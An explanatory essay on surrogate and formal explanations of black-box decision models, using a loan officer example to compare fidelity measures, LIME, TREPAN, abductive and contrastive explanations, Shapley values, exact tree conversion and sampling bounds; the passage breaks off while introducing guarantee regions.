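# Faithful and understandable surrogate explanations for human oversight of high-stakes models

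## What surrogate explanations are and how they are tested

A surrogate explanation is a simpler model or rule that stands in for a complex machine-learning model so that people can review the complex model's decisions. Models now help decide loan applications, medical diagnoses and college admissions. Many of them are black boxes, which means that people can see the output for a given input but cannot directly see the reasons for it. To oversee such a model, a person must be able to understand, question and override its outputs, which requires more information than the outputs alone.

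A loan officer might have to approve or override the decisions of a model made up of several hundred decision trees. The model takes in forty fields from an application and outputs "deny". The officer cannot trace that many trees by hand, so she gets a short rule instead: the model denies applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of income and who have held their job for less than two years. She may know that the debt figure includes a car loan the applicant paid off last month, or that the "new job" is the old job after a merger, and either fact gives her a ground for overriding the denial. But the rule only helps her if it correctly describes how the model decides. If the denial actually depended on the applicant's postcode, she has examined a reason that played no part in the decision.

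Let $f$ be the model, $X$ the set of possible applications and $g$ the surrogate, which comes from a family of models simple enough to read, such as small trees or weighted sums of a few features. A global surrogate imitates $f$ across all of $X$, while a local one imitates it only near one application $x$ and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that the choice depends on the task, since someone looking for bias needs to know the model's general patterns, while someone asking why the bank rejected a particular application needs the local reasons.

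Fidelity is the measured agreement between the outputs of $g$ and the outputs of $f$ on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no decisions on $N$ applications it is the share on which the two coincide:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) = f(x_i)\}$$

The formula does not include whether the applicants later repaid. If $f$ is wrong about a thousand people and $g$ makes the same errors, $g$ has perfect fidelity on them.

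### Two ways of building one: TREPAN and LIME

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described a global method from the mid-1990s called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. TREPAN first labels every training example with the network's output instead of the true answer. It then grows the tree one node at a time, expanding the node where fidelity could improve most. It scores this potential as the share of cases that reach the node, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree disagrees with the network. Ordinary tree-learning runs short of data deep in a tree because few training examples reach those nodes. TREPAN instead generates artificial examples that satisfy all the tests above a node and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each new test. A test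 may take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". A node stays a leaf once sampling indicates, with high probability, that nearly all the cases reaching it fall in one class. In the experiments, the tree stopped growing at 15 internal nodes.

The extracted trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four datasets (heart disease, Congressional votes and two DNA problems). On the heart data, the TREPAN tree correctly classified 81.8% of patients, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a standard tree trained directly on the data. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by counting nodes and symbols, and did not test whether people could read the trees.

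Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating the whole model. An explanation often cannot be completely faithful, they argued, unless it is the complete description of the model, so they asked only for faithfulness near one case. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works as follows on a loan application $x$:

1. Make many altered copies $z$ of the application. In each, keep some fields and replace the others, for instance with typical values, and record which fields survived as a string of ones and zeros, $z'$.
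2. Run every copy through $f$ and note its output, here the probability of denial.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Pick at most $K$ fields and fit a weighted sum $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$.

The fitted weights $w$ are the explanation. A large positive weight on the debt ratio means that, around this applicant, the debt ratio pushes the model towards denial.

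Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw that held-out accuracy had not revealed. Their example was a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to one class. LIME also has known weaknesses. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) collects studies in which repeated runs on the same case gave different explanations, or in which the altered copies missed the part of the model's boundary that mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that if $f$ bends sharply even close to $x$, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

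### What an average hides

Suppose a bank tests a global surrogate on 1,000 past applicants and finds that it agrees with the model on 950. Its fidelity is 95%, as good as TREPAN's better results. But if 40 of the 50 disagreements fall among 100 self-employed applicants, fidelity is 60% in that group and about 99% among the other 900. An officer who relies on the surrogate to review self-employed applicants would be misinformed about the model's decision in two cases out of five, despite the 95% overall fidelity.

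*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures this gap as the average fidelity minus the fidelity in the worst group. The gap is 35 percentage points in this example. The paper's audit found smaller but still considerable gaps in practice. Across four explanation methods and datasets on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and fell up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups.

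The direction of the errors also matters. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Suppose the model approves 30 of the 100 self-employed applicants (30%) and 630 of the other 900 (70%). If all 40 disagreements among the self-employed are cases that the model denies and the surrogate approves, and the ten among the other applicants are split evenly between the two directions, the surrogate approves 70% of both groups, and anyone who audits the model through it will find no disparity.

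Splitting by group helps only if someone has thought of the right group. The strictest standard is a worst-case one, which requires $g(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in a stated region $R$, so one counterexample refutes it. A sample of 1,000 applicants cannot establish such a claim when $R$ contains millions of possible applications. Establishing it requires a guarantee, meaning a proved statement about the region. For some models, a guarantee can come from a verifier, a program that either proves a property over all of $R$ or looks for an input that violates it.

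### True of the behaviour, or of the computation

Fidelity is a number, whereas faithfulness is the property of being true of the model. Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and uses a separate term if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism.

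A surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. He trained a sparse replacement to predict the outputs of a tiny network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the replacement developed a component, absent from the original network, that had memorised that point. Olah offers the result as preliminary and with low confidence, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model whose true workings were known. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still matched the behaviour. Such mismatches matter because two mechanisms that agreed in testing may give different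 outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Behavioural faithfulness is probably enough for a loan officer, provided that the surrogate and the model agree on applications like the one in front of her.

Even on the behavioural reading, people can disagree about what an explanation means. For example, a model might deny anyone with low income or a past default, and an applicant might have both. The explanation "low income" passes a test of sufficiency, because the model still denies the applicant when everything except income is set to an acceptable value. It fails a test of whether the decision depended on low income, because the model would deny the applicant for the default even if their income were acceptable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite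 orders, and they argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which criterion applies.

US lenders must send a notice to consumers they turn down, and the official interpretation of the rule requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice goes to the applicant rather than to a reviewing officer, but it shows that a false reason can be a legal problem even when the decision was sound. A false reason is worse when it is convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how persuasive people find an explanation, and warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst outcome.

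### The model and the world

A faithful explanation of a loan model describes the model but does not tell the officer why people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this limit remains even in the ideal case. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither tests how the outcomes come about. Their argument is about scientific models, but it also applies to loan models. A model might predict default very well from the hour at which people apply, and a perfectly faithful explanation would report that reliance without showing that the hour causes default.

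In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%. So the surrogate tracked the network closely but did not capture its accuracy advantage over a plain linear model.

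Part of this result must generalise, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model on the same data. A linear surrogate therefore cannot reproduce any accuracy the network adds beyond that model. The further drop from 78% to 67% is less certain to generalise. If the network had learned the average cost for each kind of patient exactly, the best linear fit to the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the data, so the drop suggests systematic errors in this network or in the fitting. Eshbaugh tested only linear surrogates, and the insurance data are his one clear case of a high-fidelity surrogate doing worse than the plain linear model.

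Fidelity is still useful to a reviewer. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on bad reasons. A loan officer likewise wants an explanation that faithfully reproduces the model's bad reasons, because her job is to catch them, but she has to use her own knowledge of lending to recognize them as bad.

### What a person can do with an explanation

Counting the nodes of a tree or capping a weighted sum at $K$ fields is a guess about what readers can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing the readers directly. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, the officer reads the rule about debts and job tenure, opens a new file and predicts "deny". What-if questions also test whether people understand how changing the input affects the output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version,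 the officer says what would have to change for the denial to become an approval. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants predicted the model's output on an altered input.

Such tests need a control, since an experienced loan officer will correctly guess many of the model's decisions without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it. If she scores 80% without it and 82% with it, the explanation can be credited with at most two percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. This inference seems sound when the score rises. When it does not, the explanation may be false, or it may be true but unusable, and only a separate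 measurement of fidelity can distinguish the two. Researchers have also begun to replace human predictors with language models to save money and time, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make predictions without using the explanation.

Spotting an error is the task closest to oversight. An officer could predict the model's every output and still accept a denial based on a car loan that has been repaid. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do any of these tasks with formally correct explanations.

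Researchers disagree about what to require of explanations for high-stakes models. Some want proof that an explanation holds for every input in a stated region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that can produce such proofs and identifies scale as their main difficulty. Others would replace the surrogate with an interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small tree, that makes the decisions itself, which leaves no gap between $g$ and $f$ to measure. They can cite Vidal and Ferry's point that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task, so choosing an interpretable one may sacrifice little accuracy. A third group judges explanations by what people can do with them, and would accept an inexact simplification if officers who use it overturn more of the wrong denials and leave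 the correct ones in place.

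## The case for guarantees: proving why a single decision was made

A loan officer uses a surrogate because she cannot read the model itself, so she usually has no way of noticing when the surrogate's explanation is false. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and others who work on formal explainability therefore argue that when a decision can harm someone, an explanation that may misdescribe the model is not acceptable evidence about it.

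Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) use a bank loan as their example in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. Some popular methods explain a decision by picking out a few facts from the application, but earlier research had found that the same facts can fit both an application that the model declines and one that it approves. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model denied an applicant because he rents his home and has debts above 40% of his income. If the model approves another renter with the same debts, those two facts were not enough to determine the denial, and the officer still does not know what was. A good average score for the method does not help the applicant, who needs the explanation of his own denial to be true. Izza and colleagues conclude that methods that treat the model as a black box, including LIME, should not be used in high-risk settings.

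One alternative to surrogate explanations comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that circuits and programs meet their specifications. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) surveys the results. Each explanation is a mathematical claim about the model that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. Proving the claim usually requires access to the model's inner structure, such as its trees or weights, whereas LIME needs only the model's outputs.

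### Enough to fix the output, enough to change it

Number the features $F = \{1, \dots, m\}$, let $v$ be the application in question and let $f(v)$ be the model's output for it. For a set of features $S$, write $x_S = v_S$ when application $x$ has the same values as $v$ on every feature in $S$. The set $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x \in X:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if anyone removes a feature from it. It answers the question "why this output?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not another output?". It is a set $Y$ such that

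$$\exists x \in X:\quad x_{F \setminus Y} = v_{F \setminus Y} \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \neq f(v)$$

and no smaller set inside $Y$ has this property. In words, changing only the features in $Y$ can change the output, and changing only some of them cannot. For a model that outputs a number, such as an interest rate, a tolerance can replace strict equality. Neither definition mentions a sample or a neighbourhood around the applicant. Both range over every possible application.

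Take a model with four yes-or-no features that denies a loan (output 1) according to

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

Here $x_1$ means that debt payments exceed 40% of income, $x_2$ that the applicant has held her job for less than two years, $x_3$ that she already has a loan from this bank, and $x_4$ that she is behind on repaying it. An applicant for whom all four are true has the input $(1,1,1,1)$, and the model denies her.

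Features 1 and 2 together are enough for the denial, whatever values the other two take, and neither is enough alone. The same holds for features 3 and 4. The abductive explanations are therefore $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. To get an approval, at least one feature in each pair has to change, so the contrastive explanations are $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$.

The officer can draw a wrong conclusion from a single abductive explanation even though it is true. Suppose she receives $\{1,2\}$ and knows that the debt figure includes a car loan the applicant has repaid. She might expect the model to approve the loan once she corrects the file, but features 3 and 4 would still force a denial. She could have seen this from the contrastive explanations, since none of them consists of feature 1 alone.

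Each family determines the other. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element makes it miss one. The set $\{1,2\}$ hits all four contrastive explanations because feature 1 is in $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$, and feature 2 is in $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. It is minimal because it would miss $\{1,3\}$ without feature 1 and $\{2,3\}$ without feature 2. The only other minimal hitting set is $\{3,4\}$. Conversely, a minimal set that hits both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ contains exactly one feature from each, which gives the four contrastive explanations.

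The relationship in this example holds in general. A set $S$ fails to be sufficient exactly when changing features outside $S$ can alter the output, that is, when some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside $S$. So $S$ is sufficient if and only if it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sets that do this are called minimal hitting sets. The same reasoning works with the two kinds of explanation swapped. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) traces this property to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. Because of it, a program that has found every explanation of one kind can derive those of the other kind without examining the model again.

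It also follows that abductive and contrastive explanations use the same features overall. A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. A contrastive explanation closely resembles an adversarial example, which is an altered input that changes the model's output. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant. Here, "minimal" refers to which features change, not to the size of the changes.

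### Finding an explanation one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm computes one abductive explanation. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, which is trivially sufficient. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the output can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Processing the example's features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the following run.

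| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No, features 3 and 4 force a denial | Feature 1 stays free |
| 2 | 3, 4 | No, for the same reason | Feature 2 stays free |
| 3 | 4 | Yes, at $(0,1,0,1)$ | Feature 3 goes back in |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, at $(0,1,1,0)$ | Feature 4 goes back in |

The algorithm returns $\{3,4\}$ after four queries. One pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed. If the algorithm could not free feature 3 while feature 4 was fixed, it could not free it later with fewer features fixed. An application with forty fields takes forty queries, although it has about a trillion subsets of fields. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contrasts this with computing exact Shapley values, a feature-scoring method discussed below, which requires examining every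 subset.

The explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the features. Freeing them in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 returns $\{1,2\}$ instead, so two officers could receive different and equally true reasons for the same denial. A lender that would rather cite late repayments than a short job history could do so by choosing the order. The algorithm also guarantees only that no feature in its answer is superfluous, so it may return an explanation with ten features when another has two.

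Running the procedure backwards gives a contrastive explanation. The algorithm starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if the output can still change. Testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 returns $\{2,4\}$.

The hard part is answering the queries. With four yes-or-no features, a verifier could run the model on all sixteen inputs, but forty fields allow far too many combinations. For a single decision tree, the verifier can check whether the fixed values block every path to a leaf with a different output. For more complicated models, a program translates the model into logical constraints or linear inequalities, adds the fixed values and the requirement that the output differ from the original one, and passes everything to a general-purpose solver. Any solution is a counterexample, an input on which the model decides differently. If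 the solver proves that no solution exists, the claim holds for every application, without anyone running the model on each one.

How long it takes to find one explanation depends on the kind of model. Marques-Silva lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers among those for which the time grows only polynomially. In a monotone classifier, raising a feature's value can push the output in only one direction. The four-feature loan model is monotone because a further "yes" can only push it towards denial. The verifier can therefore set every free feature to 0, run the model once and see whether it still denies the loan. Researchers have proved that finding an explanation is computationally hard in the worst case for decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles, including the officer's model with several hundred trees. Marques-Silva argues that worst cases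 are a poor guide to practice, because modern solvers can efficiently find explanations for many tree ensembles. He concedes that medium and large neural networks have been a challenge since the field began.

A bug in the solver or the translation program could produce a false proof. According to Marques-Silva, the first work on certifying computed explanations covered only monotone classifiers.

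Real applications also contain numbers, and for these the basic definition gives a narrower guarantee than the officer might expect. If an applicant has debts of 43% of her income and has been in her job for fourteen months, an abductive explanation with these two features guarantees a denial only for people with exactly those figures. Marques-Silva describes inflated explanations, which widen each value to a range over which the proof still holds. The officer might then see "debts above 40% of income and less than two years in the job", which covers far more applicants and looks like a rule the officer could use. Some abductive explanations are still too long for a person to take in, and Izza and colleagues shorten them by accepting a high probability of the same output instead of certainty.

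### The dispute over Shapley values

Formal explanations have a much more popular rival in SHAP, a tool that gives every feature a numerical score. Its scores are based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats features as players. The value of a set $S$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary:

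$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x) \mid x_S = v_S\,]$$

A feature's score is the change in this average when the feature joins the set, averaged over all the orders in which features could join.

The formal school argues that such scores, even when computed exactly, can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $3/2$ if $x_2 = 1$ and $-1/2$ if $x_2 = 0$. The task is to explain the output 1 at the input $(1,1)$. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees that output whatever the value of $x_2$, so $\{1\}$ is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant.

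If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is $3/4$ with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, $5/4$ with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. The scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

So feature 1, which determines the output, scores zero, and feature 2, which is irrelevant, gets all the credit. Fixing $x_1$ raises the average output by a quarter when $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by a quarter when $x_2$ is known, so the two effects cancel. Feature 2's score comes entirely from inputs with $x_1 = 0$, which differ from the case being explained in the feature that determines its output.

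Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the sixteen possible inputs. Their totals imply a lower rate per input, about one in ten (105,184 of 1,048,544). An irrelevant feature had the highest score of all in 1.9% of the functions and in fewer than 0.2% of the inputs. Most of these functions are unlike anything people would train on data, so the count shows that misrankings are not rare in principle but is only weak evidence of how often they occur in a bank. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same fault, so it does not depend on abrupt jumps in the output.

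Defenders of the scores can reply that the scores measure something different. *We need to explain our explanations* makes the general point that each way of defining the Shapley game measures how features contributed to an outcome relative to the expected outcome of some reference population. In the two-feature example, a person who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ should raise her estimate of the output from $3/4$ to $5/4$, and a score that reflects this is not a mistake. Huang and Marques-Silva grant that someone might see no problem in two measures of importance that disagree, but they argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance for a decision because it plays no part in keeping the output as it is or in changing it with the fewest alterations.

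I think the critics are right where the officer is concerned. She wants to know which feature decided this denial, and if that feature scored zero, she would check the wrong line of the file. But the counterexample does not show that the scores are unsuitable for an analyst who wants to know what affects the model's outputs across a population.

Another defence of SHAP is its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge that it has limitations but point to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. The discoveries are better evidence than the citations, but a scientist can test an idea from a misleading score in an experiment, while the loan officer usually has to decide on the file in front of her.

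The software also introduces errors because it approximates the scores instead of computing them exactly. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), the SHAP library marked some input features as relevant even though all their connections to the network's hidden layer had zero weight. Such features cannot affect any output, so the reply about different questions does not justify this result.

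Part of the dispute is about the choice of $v(S)$, the function that assigns a value to each set. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that Shapley values depend on this function. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but set $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient and to 0 if it is not. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the loan example, each of the four features scores a quarter.

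They compared the rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap among the top features) to 1 (the same order). Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers, but it fell to 0.05 on another dataset and to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, though these results count against SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the corrected scores lose the guarantee over all inputs that motivated the approach.

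### What the proof leaves open

A proof that features 1 and 2 force a denial remains valid even if the model is wrong to deny such people, or if the debt figure still includes the repaid car loan. The officer has to catch such errors herself, as with any faithful explanation.

The other gap is that the phrase "whatever the other features are" in the definitions above covers impossible combinations. In the loan example, nobody can be behind on repaying a loan from the bank without having one, so $x_4 = 1$ implies $x_3 = 1$. If the verifier checks only possible applicants, feature 4 is sufficient by itself, and the abductive explanations become $\{4\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. The contrastive explanations shrink to $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$.

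The explanation $\{3,4\}$ remains true even if we ignore the constraint, because a set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over the realistic ones. The officer merely reads one feature too many. Contrastive explanations are more fragile. The set $\{1,3\}$ implies that the applicant could be approved if she reduced her debts and had no loan from the bank while still being behind on repaying that loan, which is impossible.

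Marques-Silva describes a remedy in which a program infers constraints on the inputs and then computes explanations only over inputs that satisfy them. Constraints that follow from the meaning of the fields, like the one about repayments, are safe. Constraints inferred from past applications are less safe, because a new applicant may have a combination of values that is missing from the bank's records, and the proof would not cover that applicant.

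## Proving where a surrogate agrees with the model

An abductive explanation covers one decision, so an officer who reviews hundreds of applications needs a new one for each. A surrogate can cover many applications at once, but the officer has to know where it agrees with the model. The strongest guarantee covers every possible application, but proving it requires access to the model's full inner structure. Weaker guarantees only require running the model on chosen inputs, but they cover a limited region, allow a small share of errors or hold only with high probability.

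### One tree with the same outputs as a forest

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) convert an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. They look for the smallest such tree, measured by either depth (the largest number of tests on any path) or number of leaves. The tree's fidelity is therefore 100% on any set of inputs.

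The method works because an ensemble has only finitely many thresholds. Suppose three one-question trees vote on a loan and the majority decides. The first votes to deny if debt payments exceed 40% of income, the second if they exceed 30%, and the third if the applicant has held her job for less than two years. These thresholds divide all applicants into six cells, and every applicant in a cell gets the same output.

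| Time in job | Debt up to 30% | Debt 30–40% | Debt above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more | approve | approve | deny |
| Less than two years | approve | deny | deny |

A region is a rectangular block of cells. If all its cells have the same output, one leaf is enough and the required depth $\Phi$ is 0. Otherwise the tree has to split the region $R$ at some threshold, and the smallest possible depth is

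$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits}} \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}$$

The algorithm is a dynamic programme, so it solves each smaller region once, stores the answer and reuses it. In the example, a tree that tests debt first needs a depth of three, because one of the two parts still needs two more tests. A tree that tests job tenure first separates the two rows of the table, and each row needs only one more test. The smallest depth is therefore two, and the best first test is job tenure.

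The number of cells is the product of $(|H_j| + 1)$ over all features, where $|H_j|$ is the number of thresholds on feature $j$. Forty features with nine thresholds each would produce $10^{40}$ cells. Vidal and colleagues avoid most of the work with two shortcuts. First, a tree that is correct on a region is also correct on any part of it, so the part never needs a deeper tree, which rules out many splits in advance. Second, if the left part of a split already needs at least as much depth as the right part, moving the threshold further right cannot help, so the algorithm can find the best threshold on each feature by binary search.

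The worst case still takes exponential time. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree agrees with the ensemble everywhere is too. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. But according to Vidal and Ferry, solvers for one large class of these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

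The experiments used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives average numbers of leaves.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Exact tree with least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
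| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

On the credit data, the smallest exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces, and the algorithm found it in under a second. On the breast cancer data, the smallest exact tree has almost fifteen times as many leaves as the forest and took 23 minutes to find. The number of leaves overstates how hard it is to review one case, since a reader follows only one path. In the shallowest exact trees for the credit data, the longest path has about nine tests on average. An officer can follow nine tests, although she would find it much harder to understand the whole tree.

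These forests are much smaller than the officer's model, which has several hundred trees and forty fields. In tests with up to 17 features and 20 trees, running time grew exponentially with the number of features and much more slowly with the number of trees. Vidal and colleagues also built a faster version that keeps the guarantee, but its tree may not be the smallest possible. It chooses each split from 1,000 randomly selected cells, and when all of those have the same output, a solver checks whether the rest of the region does too. Its trees were on average about 23% deeper than necessary. This version took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 examples.

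Many leaves of an exact tree cover people who cannot exist, such as Vidal and colleagues' example of someone both "male" and "pregnant". They therefore delete every split that has no training example on one side. This cuts the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while average accuracy drops only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest on every input. On the breast cancer data, its accuracy was 94.6% compared with the forest's 95.3%, so it must have disagreed with the forest on some patients outside the training data.

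Later work tries to keep a proof of agreement but limit it to realistic inputs. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes superfluous trees from an ensemble and reweights the others so that the predictions provably stay the same on every input. Its conclusion suggests requiring this only for plausible inputs. *PINE* (2026) does so, on the grounds that requiring agreement in rarely observed regions limits how far an ensemble can shrink. The officer would then have to check whether a new applicant falls in the covered region. Both methods produce a smaller ensemble, which may still be too large to read. According to *PACE* (2026), a single tree that matches the ensemble exactly may also stay very large in practice.

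All of these methods need the ensemble's thresholds and weights. The bank or its supplier has them, but an outside auditor may only be able to submit applications and see the results. Exact agreement is still possible if the region contains few enough inputs. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a small regression tree to an image classifier and guarantees perfect fidelity under certain conditions. One example divides a photograph of a dog into 11 segments, each visible or hidden. This gives only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions, so one could run the model on all of them and give each its own leaf if necessary. The guarantee would cover only those versions of that photograph.

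### What a sample without disagreements proves

Nobody can run a model on every possible loan application, so an auditor without access to its structure has to rely on samples. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ disagree on a share $p$ of a population. The probability that $n$ independent draws from it contain no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this probability would be below $\delta$. An auditor who has seen $n$ draws without a disagreement can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

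$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For 10,000 applications and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), the bound is $4.6/10{,}000$, or about 0.046%. Up to 460 disagreements in a million applications would be consistent with the sample. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 4.6 million applications. This may be practical for a loan model, since the auditor only needs the model's outputs and does not have to wait to see who repays.

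Most surrogates simple enough to read will disagree with the model somewhere in such a sample. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed disagreement rate. For the same sample size and confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a surrogate that disagreed on 5% of the sample disagrees on at most 6.5% of the population.

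Both bounds hold only if the auditor fixed the surrogate before drawing the sample. If an analyst adjusts the surrogate until it fits these 10,000 cases, agreement on them proves much less. The bounds also apply only to the population the sample came from. If the bank tests a surrogate on last year's applicants and then starts lending to students, the result does not cover the students. The disagreements may again be concentrated in a small group. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants and all 460 possible disagreements per million fall within it, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 46% of that group.

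### A box in which the surrogate holds

A local surrogate such as LIME's is accurate near one applicant, but the officer does not know how far "near" extends. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, define the region where the surrogate applies as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, for example debts of 35% to 50% of income and 6 to 22 months in the job. The officer can check whether the explanation applies to another applicant by comparing that applicant's values with the limits.

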